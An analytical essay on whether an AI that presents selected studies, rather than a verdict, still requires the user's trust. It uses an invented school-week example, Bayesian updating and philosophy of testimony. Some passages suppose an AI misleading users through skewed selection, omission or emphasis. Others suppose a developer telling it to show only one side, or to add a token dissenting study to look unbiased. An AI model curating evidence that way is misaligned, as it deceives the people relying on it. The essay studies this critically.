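# Trust in curation when an AI presents evidence instead of a verdict

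## The case for balanced answers and the objection from curation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can search for research papers and summarise them. When someone asks about a disputed matter of fact, the AI can give a verdict, which says what it thinks the evidence shows, or a balanced answer, which presents evidence or arguments on each side without a verdict. The studies in a balanced answer are curated evidence, meaning that the AI selected them from a larger literature and wrote the summaries. People who favour balanced answers think they inform users without deciding for them. The objection from curation is that users who rely on the AI's choice of studies still depend on the AI, perhaps just as much as they would on a verdict.

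Suppose a school district is considering a four-day week, and a parent asks an AI whether the change lowers test scores. Of the twenty studies in this invented example, all similar in size and quality, sixteen find little effect and four find a loss. The AI might give the verdict that a four-day week probably makes little difference to scores. Or it might describe three studies that found little effect and three that found a loss, and leave the judgement to the parent. Every sentence in that balanced answer could be true, and the parent could still come away believing that researchers are evenly split.

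### What the balanced answer offers

A parent who reads only the verdict has little basis for accepting or rejecting it, whereas the six summaries provide reasons. The parent may notice that one of the losses was in maths, which this particular child finds hard, or that another study covered only tiny rural schools, and can weigh the results accordingly. A parent who disagrees with the AI can then point to something specific. The parent also does the weighing, which many people value whether or not they reach the right conclusion. OpenAI gives a reason of this kind in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

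People may also get worse at weighing evidence if a machine always does it for them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) name "cognitive deskilling" as a risk of poorly aligned AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Regular practice with real studies seems a sensible precaution.

Another advantage of balanced answers is that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of them. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on twenty divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then read one answer without knowing which model had written it. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging tradeoffs. Approval from the opposing sides differed by less than 5%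 on average. Readers gave higher approval to answers that took their own side, but the difference was less than 10%.

The result does not carry over easily to the school week. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. On a question of value, a paragraph for each side need not misstate anything. The parent's question has a literature behind it that leans one way, and equal paragraphs can hide the lean. (Whether the district *should* adopt a four-day week is partly a question of value, since families differ on what a free Friday is worth, but the parent asked about scores.)

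The ratings also don't show that a selection was fair, because a reader can think an answer is fair without knowing what the AI left out. Participants scored the answers separately for approval, bias, fairness and inclusion of their own view, but these scores were so closely correlated that Stray and colleagues interpreted them as a single underlying attitude, approval influenced by ideology.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

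The Model Spec in force at the end of 2026 dates from October 29 of that year. OpenAI introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised it around five values, two of which bear on balance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes a longer passage on agency in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). In that passage, OpenAI wants the model to bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without substituting its own judgement. The passage concerns what a user really wants, not what is true about the world, but its reasoning is the same as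 in the autonomy case for balanced answers. It is also open to the same objection, because a model that brings up considerations has to choose which ones.

OpenAI's October 2025 edition contains much more specific rules about balance. The company has revised the document three times since. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the entries for December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concern teenage users, false premises in questions and the limits of a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". But OpenAI did change some default behaviours in that last revision, so the rules that follow represent the company's position in October 2025 and are probably close to its position now.

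On moral questions, OpenAI told its models to present context and generally take no stance. On factual questions, it told them to rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where several perspectives exist, the model should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. OpenAI also warned against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. It listed selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints among the ways a model might steer a user, and it said that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is lying.

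The three-and-three answer seems to violate the rule of proportionate attention, because it gives half the space to a finding that only a fifth of the studies support. The warning about false neutrality probably does not apply, since four respectable studies amount to a valid opposing view. The rule against lying by omission applies only if the AI knew about the other fourteen studies and held them back. An AI whose search found only six papers has withheld nothing deliberately, yet its answer misleads the parent just as much. Honesty rules govern what the model tries to do, so following them does not guarantee a selection that leaves the parent with an accurate belief.

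These were also defaults, and OpenAI let companies that build products on its models change them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the end user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promised that outside customisation would not introduce omissions that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. That promise does not cover someone asking about school weeks through a third-party app.

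Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which details the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The constitution also forbids Claude from being deliberately vague to avoid controversy, and it counts deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as deception, even if each statement is technically true. A three-and-three display designed to make the literature look even would break the rule against deception. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution, and the same caution applies to any document of this kind.

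So neither company's rules require equal numbers of studies on each side of a factual question. A defender of balanced answers can drop the three-and-three format and ask for a proportionate one, with perhaps four studies that found little effect and one that found a loss. That answer is better, but the parent still relies on the AI to get the proportions right.

### Four things the parent takes on trust

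Fidelity means that each cited study exists and that the AI reports its findings accurately. An answer lacks fidelity if the AI invents one of the three studies showing a loss or, less obviously, if it reports that "scores fell" when a real study found a loss only in fourth-grade maths.

An answer is complete if it includes all the studies that matter to the question. Suppose that one of the sixteen studies compared districts that lengthened the remaining four days with districts that only cut a day of teaching, and found a loss only where pupils were taught for fewer hours. That study might explain why the other studies' results differ, and it would give the parent an obvious question to ask the school. If the AI leaves it out, the answer is incomplete, even if the other summaries are accurate.

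The three-and-three display in the example lacks representativeness, the match between the mix of studies shown and the mix that exists. Half of the displayed studies found a loss, compared with a fifth of the literature. What the parent should conclude from the display depends on how the AI chose the six studies, which the display doesn't show.

Emphasis is the weight that wording, order and length give to each study. The AI could show the right mix of studies, four with little effect and one with a loss, and still put the loss first, describe it in a vivid paragraph about children falling months behind, and cover the other four in one line saying that they "did not reach significance". The parent will probably remember the loss more than the four studies that found little effect.

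An incomplete selection can be representative. If an AI shows five of the twenty studies in a ratio of four to one, it leaves out fifteen but still reflects the literature's lean. It may also omit the study on teaching hours, so a parent can get the right overall picture and miss the finding that would have helped most. Departing from the existing mix is sometimes justified. The example assumes that the twenty studies are similar in quality, but in a real literature the six best might split evenly while many weak ones leaned one way. An AI that showed only the good ones would then help the user, provided it explained the choice. However, the user would be trusting the AI to grade the studies, which is a large part of reaching a verdict.

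### The objection in premises

The objection can be set out as follows.

1. A user who receives a balanced answer draws a conclusion from the studies in it, as the AI describes them.
2. The same literature allows many selections and summaries, and some of these would lead a sensible reader to a different conclusion.
3. The user cannot tell from the answer alone whether the AI has selected and summarised well.
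4. So the user depends on the AI for the selection and the summary.
5. Selecting and summarising evidence well takes as much competence and good faith as reaching a verdict, and failures do as much damage.
6. So the user has to trust the AI as much as a verdict would require.

This wording is a reconstruction, though several of the ideas are familiar. Marchal and colleagues observe that language models already curate the information people receive, and that nobody has the time or means to master every subject. Everyone therefore depends on the knowledge and word of others, which philosophers study under the heading of testimony. Neither observation establishes premise 5, the premise the argument depends on most.

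Premise 1 is false for some users. A school researcher who already knows the literature, or a parent who opens the papers and searches for more, is not limited to what the AI displayed. Premise 3 applies more strongly to some failures than others. A parent can follow the citation to check a misreported study, but nothing on the page shows that a study is missing. A reader who is good at spotting loaded wording may catch a failure of emphasis without outside help.

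A natural reply to premise 5 is that a balanced answer seems to require less trust than a verdict. For either one, the AI must find the studies and read them correctly. For a verdict, it must also weigh them. A balanced answer leaves the weighing to the user, so on this view the parent trusts the AI with one less step.

The reply overlooks that the verdict in the example draws on all twenty studies, while the parent's own conclusion draws on only the six that the AI chose to display. The parent can now weigh the evidence, but has less of it than the AI had. If the AI shows three studies a side as a matter of format, the parent would have seen the same even split had the literature divided ten to ten, or had sixteen studies found a loss and four found little effect. The verdict would have been different in either case. A balanced answer can therefore lose information that a verdict would have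 conveyed, and it is not obvious in advance whether this loss outweighs the benefit of being able to inspect six of the studies.

### Relocation, parity and reversal

The objection combines several claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another. The modest one, the relocation claim, is that a balanced answer moves the user's dependence from the AI's conclusion to its selection and summary of the evidence. This claim requires only premises 1 to 4 and leaves open whether the dependence also shrinks. An experimenter could test it by giving similar readers different selections of studies from the same literature, all accurately described. If the readers' beliefs varied with the selection, that would support the claim. Evidence against it would be that readers allowed for missing studies or looked for them, and so reached roughly the same beliefs whichever studies they saw first.

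The parity claim holds that curated evidence requires as much trust as a verdict. One workable measure of that trust is how often, and how badly, users go wrong when the AI does. A study could give some people a faulty verdict and others faulty curated evidence from the same AI. If both groups go wrong equally often and equally badly, the parity claim looks right. If the group given evidence catches more of the AI's mistakes, the claim looks wrong and the case for autonomy becomes much stronger, provided that group does no worse when the AI is right. This condition is needed because a display that leaves everyone undecided also protects them from bad verdicts, without helping them decide well. The AI's record also matters, since a system that finds and reports studies reliably but judges them poorly would need less trust as a curator than as a judge.

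The reversal claim is that curated evidence *can* require more trust than a verdict, so a few clear cases are enough to establish it. The school week example may be one, since the same AI could give a sound verdict and a misleading display of the evidence. In practice, it matters more how often this happens outside invented examples. It would happen often if AI systems judged questions better than they reported the underlying studies, or if users became less careful because the conclusion felt like their own. An objection to the reversal claim is that users can check citations, which a bare verdict doesn't provide. A parent who doubts one of the six summaries can open the paper.

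The AI could add a sentence telling the parent that these six studies come from a literature of twenty, of which sixteen found little effect. That would correct the false impression of an even split. But the parent would still have to trust the count, which is harder to check than any single study. And an AI that reports sixteen studies against four, all of similar quality, has nearly given a verdict.

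## What philosophers say about relying on someone else's selection of evidence

A parent who accepts the AI's word that sixteen studies found little effect and four found a loss has a reason to believe the claim without having the evidence for it. Philosophers discussed this situation for decades before chatbots existed, usually using doctors, physicists and newspapers as examples.

### Good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons

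In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig considers a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition p. B may know, for instance, that A has studied the matter for years. Hardwig insists that reasons like this are not evidence for p itself. Hearing about A's evidence doesn't strengthen the case for p, and a chain of people citing one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. But B can still believe p rationally, even if B could never do the research, judge its merits or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

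Hardwig thought laypeople mostly cannot escape relying on experts by looking at the evidence themselves, as a parent does when a balanced answer presents the studies. He wrote that he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but could not assess them without training in social science methods. A parent who learns that one study of school weeks matched districts by income and another did not is in much the same position. Hardwig even said that a patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and then make a diagnosis. Asking other doctors which doctor to believe is sensible, but the patient still relies on one doctor's opinion of another.

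Opening the cited papers also adds people the reader has to trust. Hardwig called most footnotes appeals to authority and illustrated this with a physics article by 99 authors. About fifty physicists had spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. A parent who reads an original study still has to trust the researchers, but no longer has to trust the AI's summary of it, which is a gain if the AI is less reliable than the researchers.

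This supports the relocation claim. It also raises the problem, which the parity claim leaves out, that the parent may weigh the studies badly even if the AI curates them perfectly. Hardwig made an exception for cases where experts disagree and nobody can say which of them is best. He said the layperson should then suspend belief or admit to believing on a nonrational basis. This advice is reasonable, but a parent who follows it after seeing three studies on each side will suspend belief even though sixteen of the twenty studies agree, because the display makes the experts look evenly divided.

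It is less clear that an AI counts as an expert in Hardwig's sense, which requires sustained and systematic inquiry. A system that has skimmed six abstracts hardly qualifies. Hardwig also thought laypeople could refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. He thought such charges matter more when laypeople make them than when the expert's peers do, because peers can test the arguments directly.

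### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought Hardwig had paid too little attention to the reasons a layperson can have for trusting one expert over another. Goldman's novice hears two supposed experts disagree, has no opinions about the field that seem worth relying on, and has no time to become an expert. The novice might still learn something from the two experts' arguments, interests, biases and track records, from credentials and other assessments of their expertise, or from what other experts believe.

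Hearing experts' arguments gives a novice only limited help in deciding whom to trust. Goldman divided an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which the novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which the novice can. A novice will rarely get what he called direct justification, which means seeing that an argument's premises are true and that its conclusion follows. Many of the premises are esoteric, and the novice will also struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Indirect justification is more promising. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice can take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, even without being able to judge the points themselves. Goldman warned against relying on quick, polished replies, since a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more.

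A balanced answer makes the indirect route harder, because the AI writes both sides. If the paragraph on studies that found a loss leaves an objection unanswered, the parent can't tell whether the researchers had no answer or the AI left it out for lack of space. Levy (2026) raises a more general difficulty in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replying to some philosophers who think experts have to answer objections publicly before laypeople can be justified in trusting them. Levy argues that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good reply from an evasive one either. Goldman could answer that the novice only needs to notice whether replies exist, but in a balanced answer the novice sees only the replies the AI chose to include.

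Novices can still judge some of the evidence directly. A parent in a large city can see why it matters that a study covered only tiny rural schools. Novices can also take funding into account. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A reader doesn't need to understand oncology to be warier of the company-sponsored studies. A bare verdict includes no such facts, and a summary provides them only if the AI includes them.

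Goldman also showed why it can be a mistake to count the experts on each side. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's word, however many there are. The same is true of someone who would agree with the first expert 80% of the time whether that expert was right or wrong. Agreement is extra evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right. Three studies that analyse the same state's test results therefore deserve less weight than three independent ones, and a short summary may not mention the overlap. Asking a second chatbot helps only to the extent that it would avoid the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both search the same index and favour the same papers.

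Goldman's distinction between two kinds of question is the part of his account that most helps defenders of balanced answers. Primary questions are about the subject itself, such as whether a four-day week lowers scores. Secondary questions are about what evidence bears on the primary ones and what leading researchers make of it. Experts in the full sense know a great deal about both, but Goldman also allowed a weaker sense for people who know the evidence thoroughly and may still be wrong about the subject. An AI that only curates evidence needs the weaker kind of expertise, not the full kind required to give verdicts.

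However, the weaker kind of expertise may be harder for outsiders to test. Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A verdict about school weeks can be roughly tested this way when districts try the change and publish their scores. No later event tests a list of six studies like this, and someone can find its gaps only by searching the literature again.

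### What an AI's silence tells the user

If the answer mentions no important study on teaching hours, the parent will probably also conclude that there isn't one, because the AI would have mentioned it. In 2010, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave an account of such inferences in which they depend on coverage, a source's reliability in passing on whatever is relevant. When coverage is good, the absence of a report is informative. In *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Bayruns García explains the account with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the report because, if it were true, she would have heard it by now from the *New York Times* or another paper.

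Goldberg set five conditions for such a belief to be reliable enough for knowledge:

1. Some source exists that tends to report matters of this kind.
2. The source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. The source has had enough time to do so.
4. The person has not come across a report.
5. The person would have come across a report if the source had issued one.

A parent who reads the whole answer easily meets the last two conditions. Timing could be a problem if a study came out last month and the AI's search index is older. But the main problem is reliable coverage. An AI that always shows three studies a side will omit every other study, important or not, so the parent can't tell from an omission whether other studies exist. If the AI picks the studies it considers most important, the parent can infer only that it found nothing it ranked above these six. That is useful, though the parent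 is relying on the AI's judgement of importance.

To be justified in the inference, and not just lucky in their source, a person must also be sensitive to the conditions that make coverage likely. Victoria knows roughly how news travels and that several papers would rush to report a war. The parent has only one answer, and usually doesn't know how many search results the AI opened or why it dropped some of them.

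Even good coverage omits small details. Levy's examples are a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini and a slight revision, from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98, in the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The public would probably not hear about either change, so nobody can dismiss such a claim by reasoning that they would have heard about it if it were true. A single study of teaching hours is a detail of this kind, but if researchers generally came to think that four-day school weeks damage learning, many parents would hear about it. The wider news system therefore gives people some support for believing a broad verdict, but they depend almost entirely on the AI for the belief that a list of studies is complete.

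Coverage can also be good on one subject and poor on another. Bayruns García describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, who hears from a co-worker that police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. The claim is true, but Jim rejects it because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. Bayruns García argues that racial injustice has made Jim's sources unreliable on that subject, however well they may cover sport. An AI could similarly cover articles in major journals thoroughly but miss many of the evaluations that school districts publish themselves. Good experiences with the journal articles would then make the parent too confident in the rest of its coverage.

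Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, argue that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence when coverage is good enough. They add that information often has to pass through several sources, as when a reporter supplies a global news agency and the agency supplies a national one. Similarly, the study on teaching hours has to get from a journal into a search index, then into the AI's results, and then into the answer. Whichever step fails, the study will be missing from the answer.

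Hundleby (2021) points out in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* that this kind of reasoning lets people dismiss surprising claims with very little discussion. That saves time when coverage is good, but in an epistemic bubble, an information environment that leaves out relevant material, it helps keep that material out. Suppose a neighbour tells the parent about the study on teaching hours, and the parent thinks "the AI would have mentioned that". The parent is then treating the AI's omission as evidence against the neighbour, and so has a reason to ignore the person who could correct the omission. A bare verdict carries less of this risk because it doesn't give the parent the impression of having seen the literature.

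Hundleby builds on Douglas Walton, who treated arguments from ignorance as presumptions that later information can overturn. In that spirit, the parent could ask the AI whether anyone has studied teaching hours. The reply might be wrong, but it would be a definite statement the parent could check against the neighbour's study.

### Does a verdict require more trust?

The main argument against the parity claim is that a verdict adds a step. Suppose an AI gives one parent a verdict and another the studies behind it. The first parent needs the AI's selection, summary and judgement all to be sound, while the second needs only the selection and summary to be. If each task goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, selection and summary both go right 81% of the time, but all three go right only 73% of the time. Different figures would change the size of the gap but not reverse it,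 because adding a requirement can't make success more likely.

The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how often every step is sound, not how often anyone reaches the right conclusion. A verdict can be right even when the summary behind it is wrong. If the AI overstates the size of a loss in two studies, or misses three of the sixteen that found little effect, "probably little difference" is still the right answer. If the verdict is always right when all three steps are sound, and right half the time otherwise, it is right about 86% of the time, which is more often than all three steps are sound. The verdict may also draw on more than the summaries, since a model can absorb much of a literature in training, and there is some evidence that models judge studies better than they report them.

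A few wrong details needn't change the conclusion of the parent with the studies either. So the reply shows that we can't tell from the number of steps which kind of answer misleads people more often, not that verdicts are safer. We would also need to know how well the parent weighs evidence.

One could object that a verdict reached through a faulty summary is right only by luck. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that this sort of luck rules out knowledge. People who conclude from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost are nearly always right, but they don't know it has lost, because they could easily have been wrong. Pritchard calls a source safe if it couldn't easily be wrong, and thinks generative AI is reliable but unsafe because it sometimes invents facts and sources. But a verdict may be safer than the details around it. When sixteen of twenty similar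 studies agree, an AI could easily get any particular detail wrong, but it could make many different small mistakes and still reach the same verdict.

The argument also matters much less in practice if most errors occur in selection. Suppose that selection is sound 70% of the time, summary 95% and judgement 98%. Selection and summary are then both sound 66.5% of the time, and all three steps are sound 65.2% of the time, so leaving out the judgement removes hardly any risk. If instead selection and summary are each sound 95% of the time and judgement only 70%, the figures are about 90% and 63%, and the parent has good reason to prefer the studies. Philosophy can't settle which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between subjects and between models.

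The comparison also assumes that the parent sees all the studies the AI used, but in the school week example the parent sees only six of twenty. The AI has to find and read the literature, as it would for a verdict, and then choose six studies that represent it fairly. A verdict doesn't require that last task, so the count no longer favours curated evidence. It would again if the AI showed all twenty, perhaps in a table with a line for each.

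### Three ways to measure dependence

People who disagree about parity often mean different things by dependence. They may mean the number of things the AI has to get right, how much the user's belief would change if the AI got something wrong, or whether the user could find the mistake. The table applies the last two meanings to some possible mistakes about the school week, assuming that the AI's verdict draws on all twenty studies.

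| The AI's mistake | Effect on a parent given a verdict | Effect on a parent given six studies | Could the parent find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It invents a study that found a loss | Probably none | Belief moves towards a loss | Yes, by looking for the paper, if the answer cites it |
| It shows three studies on each side | None | Belief moves towards an even split | Only by searching the literature |
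| It misses the study on teaching hours | Little, if the question is about the average effect | The parent misses a useful question to ask the school | Only by searching, or by hearing of it elsewhere |
| It reads all the studies correctly but weighs them badly | Belief moves to the wrong conclusion | None | Perhaps, if the studies come with the verdict |

Relying on an AI's selection of evidence can be equivalent to relying on its verdict by one measure but not by another. If an invented study changes one parent's beliefs as much as a wrong verdict changes another's, their beliefs depend equally on the AI, but only the first parent can look up the paper and discover that it doesn't exist. Or suppose that an AI shows every study it used, but its search missed half the literature. A parent who sees the studies relies on the AI for one task fewer than a parent who receives a verdict. But if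 the missing studies would have changed the answer, both parents may end up equally wrong, and neither could tell from the AI's answer that anything was missing.

Mistakes of selection, such as the three-and-three display, are especially hard to find. Pritchard gives the example of a car salesman who says nothing false but lets a customer stay badly mistaken about the condition of a car. Checking each of the salesman's statements would not reveal the customer's mistake.

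The number of tasks seems the least important of the measures. A task that the AI performs badly does little harm if the result barely affects the user's belief or if the user catches the error, but a single undetected failure can do a lot. Being able to find a mistake also protects only users who look, so a parent who never opens a citation will find an invented study as hard to detect as an omitted one.

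### Replacing the user's reasons or adding to them

In 2025, a dispute took shape over what people should do with the output of an AI that knows more than they do. Rico Hauswald had argued that an AI can be an epistemic authority, a source better placed than the user to know about some subject. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises his argument as saying that the gaps in knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those that people have with human authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replied that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. That is a reason not to treat a model like a doctor who is answerable for a diagnosis, but a weaker reason to ignore an accurate output, since people rely on thermometers without holding them responsible.

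In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could qualify as authorities and compares two ways of using them. Under what Lange calls AI Preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The argument for this view is that if the system has a better track record than the user, mixing the user's reasons into its answer will tend to make the result less accurate.

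Lange rejects this view. An AI may not have considered something the user knows, and its general success can lead people to assume that it has. Users may also be unable to tell that something has gone wrong when AI systems shape most of what they see. And someone who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained output has nothing left to reason with. Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the output counts as a weighty reason that the user adds to the others. The user defers by default, but holds back in four situations:

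- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- Evidence suggests that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A parent in none of these situations should simply defer, so in many ordinary cases the two views recommend the same thing.

Both views fit verdicts more easily than curated evidence, because they concern an output that supports a definite claim. In the school week example, the replacement view seems to favour a verdict, because if the AI weighs studies better than the parent does, a parent who asks for the studies and weighs them personally loses accuracy. The exception is an AI that is better than the parent at finding studies but no better at weighing them. The parent should then replace their own impression of what the literature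 contains with the AI's and weigh the studies themselves, as one would with Goldman's weaker kind of expert.

The total-evidence view suits curated evidence better. The parent can combine the studies with what they know about the child and the school. A list of studies also helps with the last of Lange's exceptions. A parent who has read about a trial in a nearby district can check whether it is on the list, whereas a bare verdict doesn't show whether the AI considered it. But if the AI shows only six studies and the trial isn't among them, the AI may never have found it, or may have found it and chosen to show something else. The AI could show which happened by listing everything it consulted, even if it summarised only six studies.

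To add up reasons properly, the user must also know which ones overlap. If the AI gives a verdict and the studies behind it, a parent who treats the verdict as further support for those studies counts the same evidence twice. The parent's other reasons may not be independent either. Lange warns about people surrounded by AI-curated information, and a parent's prior opinion about school weeks could come from an article whose author asked the same chatbot. Combining that opinion with the chatbot's new answer would be like counting the guru and a follower as two witnesses.

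People may want to see the studies to reach their own conclusions, as well as for accuracy. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that responsible judgement requires people to be the source of their own conclusions. On this view, a system that gives someone a conclusion, even a correct and verified one, takes over part of their role as a thinker. Someone who agrees with Elgin can accept that the AI weighs evidence better than they do and still prefer to weigh it themselves. But if the AI has chosen six studies that leave only one sensible conclusion, the person who draws it has contributed little to the judgement.

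## How much selected evidence should change a belief

Bayesian updating is the standard method in probability theory for working out how far a set of studies should move the parent's belief. It also separates the effect of the studies from the effect of what the parent assumes about the AI that picked them. The method starts from the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Someone who thinks a four-day week is as likely as not to lower scores has odds of 1 to 1. The person then multiplies those odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 4 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

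The hard part is identifying the evidence. Strictly, it is that this AI chose to show the parent three studies that found a loss. The parent may think of it as just the fact that three studies found a loss, which can have a very different likelihood ratio.

### Updating on the choice as well as the study

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. The box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty ones do. With enough signs like this to choose from, the arguer could lead a naive listener to any conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that listeners should consider how the arguer chooses what to say, and update on the arguer's having mentioned the stamp, not on the stamp alone.

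How much a report of coin flips should change a belief depends on how the reported flips were chosen. In one example, a coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose those three flips before looking, the odds are 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2) that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. If he reports three heads chosen at random whenever there are at least three, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 that it favours heads, because even a tails-biased coin gives three or more heads in ten flips 70% of the time.

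Such reports are called filtered evidence, and ignoring them altogether would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing anything unwelcome. People who already know a debate have little reason to suppose that an opponent's argument hides new evidence for their own side, so they should take the argument more or less at face value. A school researcher who sees three studies in an AI's answer is in this position. The parent, who knows only what the AI displayed, has much more reason to be careful.

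A listener can also learn from when the speaker stops. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the listener's confidence should rise as the arguer produces more points and fall when the arguer finishes, since the listener then knows there are no more. If an AI stops after three studies because of its format, the listener can't infer that there are no more. The parent could ask for more, and if a new search turned up only one further study that found a loss, that would be some evidence that few others exist.

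All this requires some idea of how the source selects evidence. Robin Hanson, commenting on the same essay, said it would be useful to know the typical filters that doctors, lawyers and teachers apply. Even with that knowledge, the full calculation may not be feasible. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* describes a mathematical problem with the Bayesian treatment itself. Simple cases are still manageable.

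### Three studies that all agree

Suppose 80% of studies find a loss if a four-day week lowers scores, and 20% do if it doesn't. An AI shows the parent three studies, all of which found a loss. If the AI picked them at random from a large literature, the probability that all three would show a loss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if a four-day week lowers scores and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.512 / 0.008 = 64, so a parent who began at even odds should be about 98% sure that a four-day week lowers scores.

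Now allow a 10% chance that the AI shows only studies that found a loss, perhaps because the developer of the app told it to. A biased AI of this kind produces the same display whatever the truth is. The probability of the display becomes:

- 0.9 × 0.512 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5608 if the hypothesis is true
- 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1072 if it is false

The ratio falls to about 5.2, so the parent should be 84% sure. If the chance of bias is 50%, the two probabilities are 0.756 and 0.504, and the ratio is 1.5. Three studies should then raise the parent's confidence only from 50% to 60%.

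If a source is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Three agreeing studies are therefore weaker evidence than this verdict when the chance of bias is above about 5%.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the 90% already covers every way the verdict can go wrong, including bias, whereas the selection of studies was perfect until the calculation added bias. Suppose instead that the verdict comes from the same doubtful AI, which has a 10% chance of announcing a loss regardless and is otherwise right 90% of the time. The probability of hearing "there is a loss" is then 0.91 if there is one and 0.19 if there isn't, for a ratio of 4.8. That is slightly weaker evidence than the three studies, but close enough to give the parity claim some support.

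But a verdict can draw on more studies than the AI displays. An unbiased AI that read twenty independent studies of this kind and went with the majority would almost never be wrong. With the same 10% chance of bias, its verdict would have a ratio of about 9.9, nearly double that of the three studies. The result depends mostly on how much more the AI has read than it shows and whether it can weigh that evidence.

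The calculation also assumes that a biased AI can always find three studies that support the hypothesis. In a literature of only five studies, it usually couldn't if the hypothesis were false, and the ratio would be about 43 instead of 5.2. Selection is therefore most dangerous in large literatures. The studies may also be less decisive than those in the example. If 60% of studies find a loss when there is one and 40% do when there isn't, three randomly chosen studies that all find a loss give a ratio of only 3.4, so the 90% verdict is better evidence even when the AI selects fairly. Finally, the calculation assumes that the three studies are independent.

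It might seem that the AI could overcome the parent's suspicion by showing more studies. When they all agree, the opposite eventually happens.

| Studies shown, all finding a loss | Ratio if the AI picks at random | Ratio with a 10% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 |

Even if the hypothesis is true, ten studies picked at random will all find a loss only 11% of the time, so a unanimous ten looks more like a biased AI's selection. A dissenting study makes the display more convincing. Three losses and one study with little effect give a ratio of 16, because the biased AI in this example would never have shown the fourth. A developer who understood this could tell the AI to include one weak opposing study to make its selection look unbiased, and the parent would have to allow for that too.

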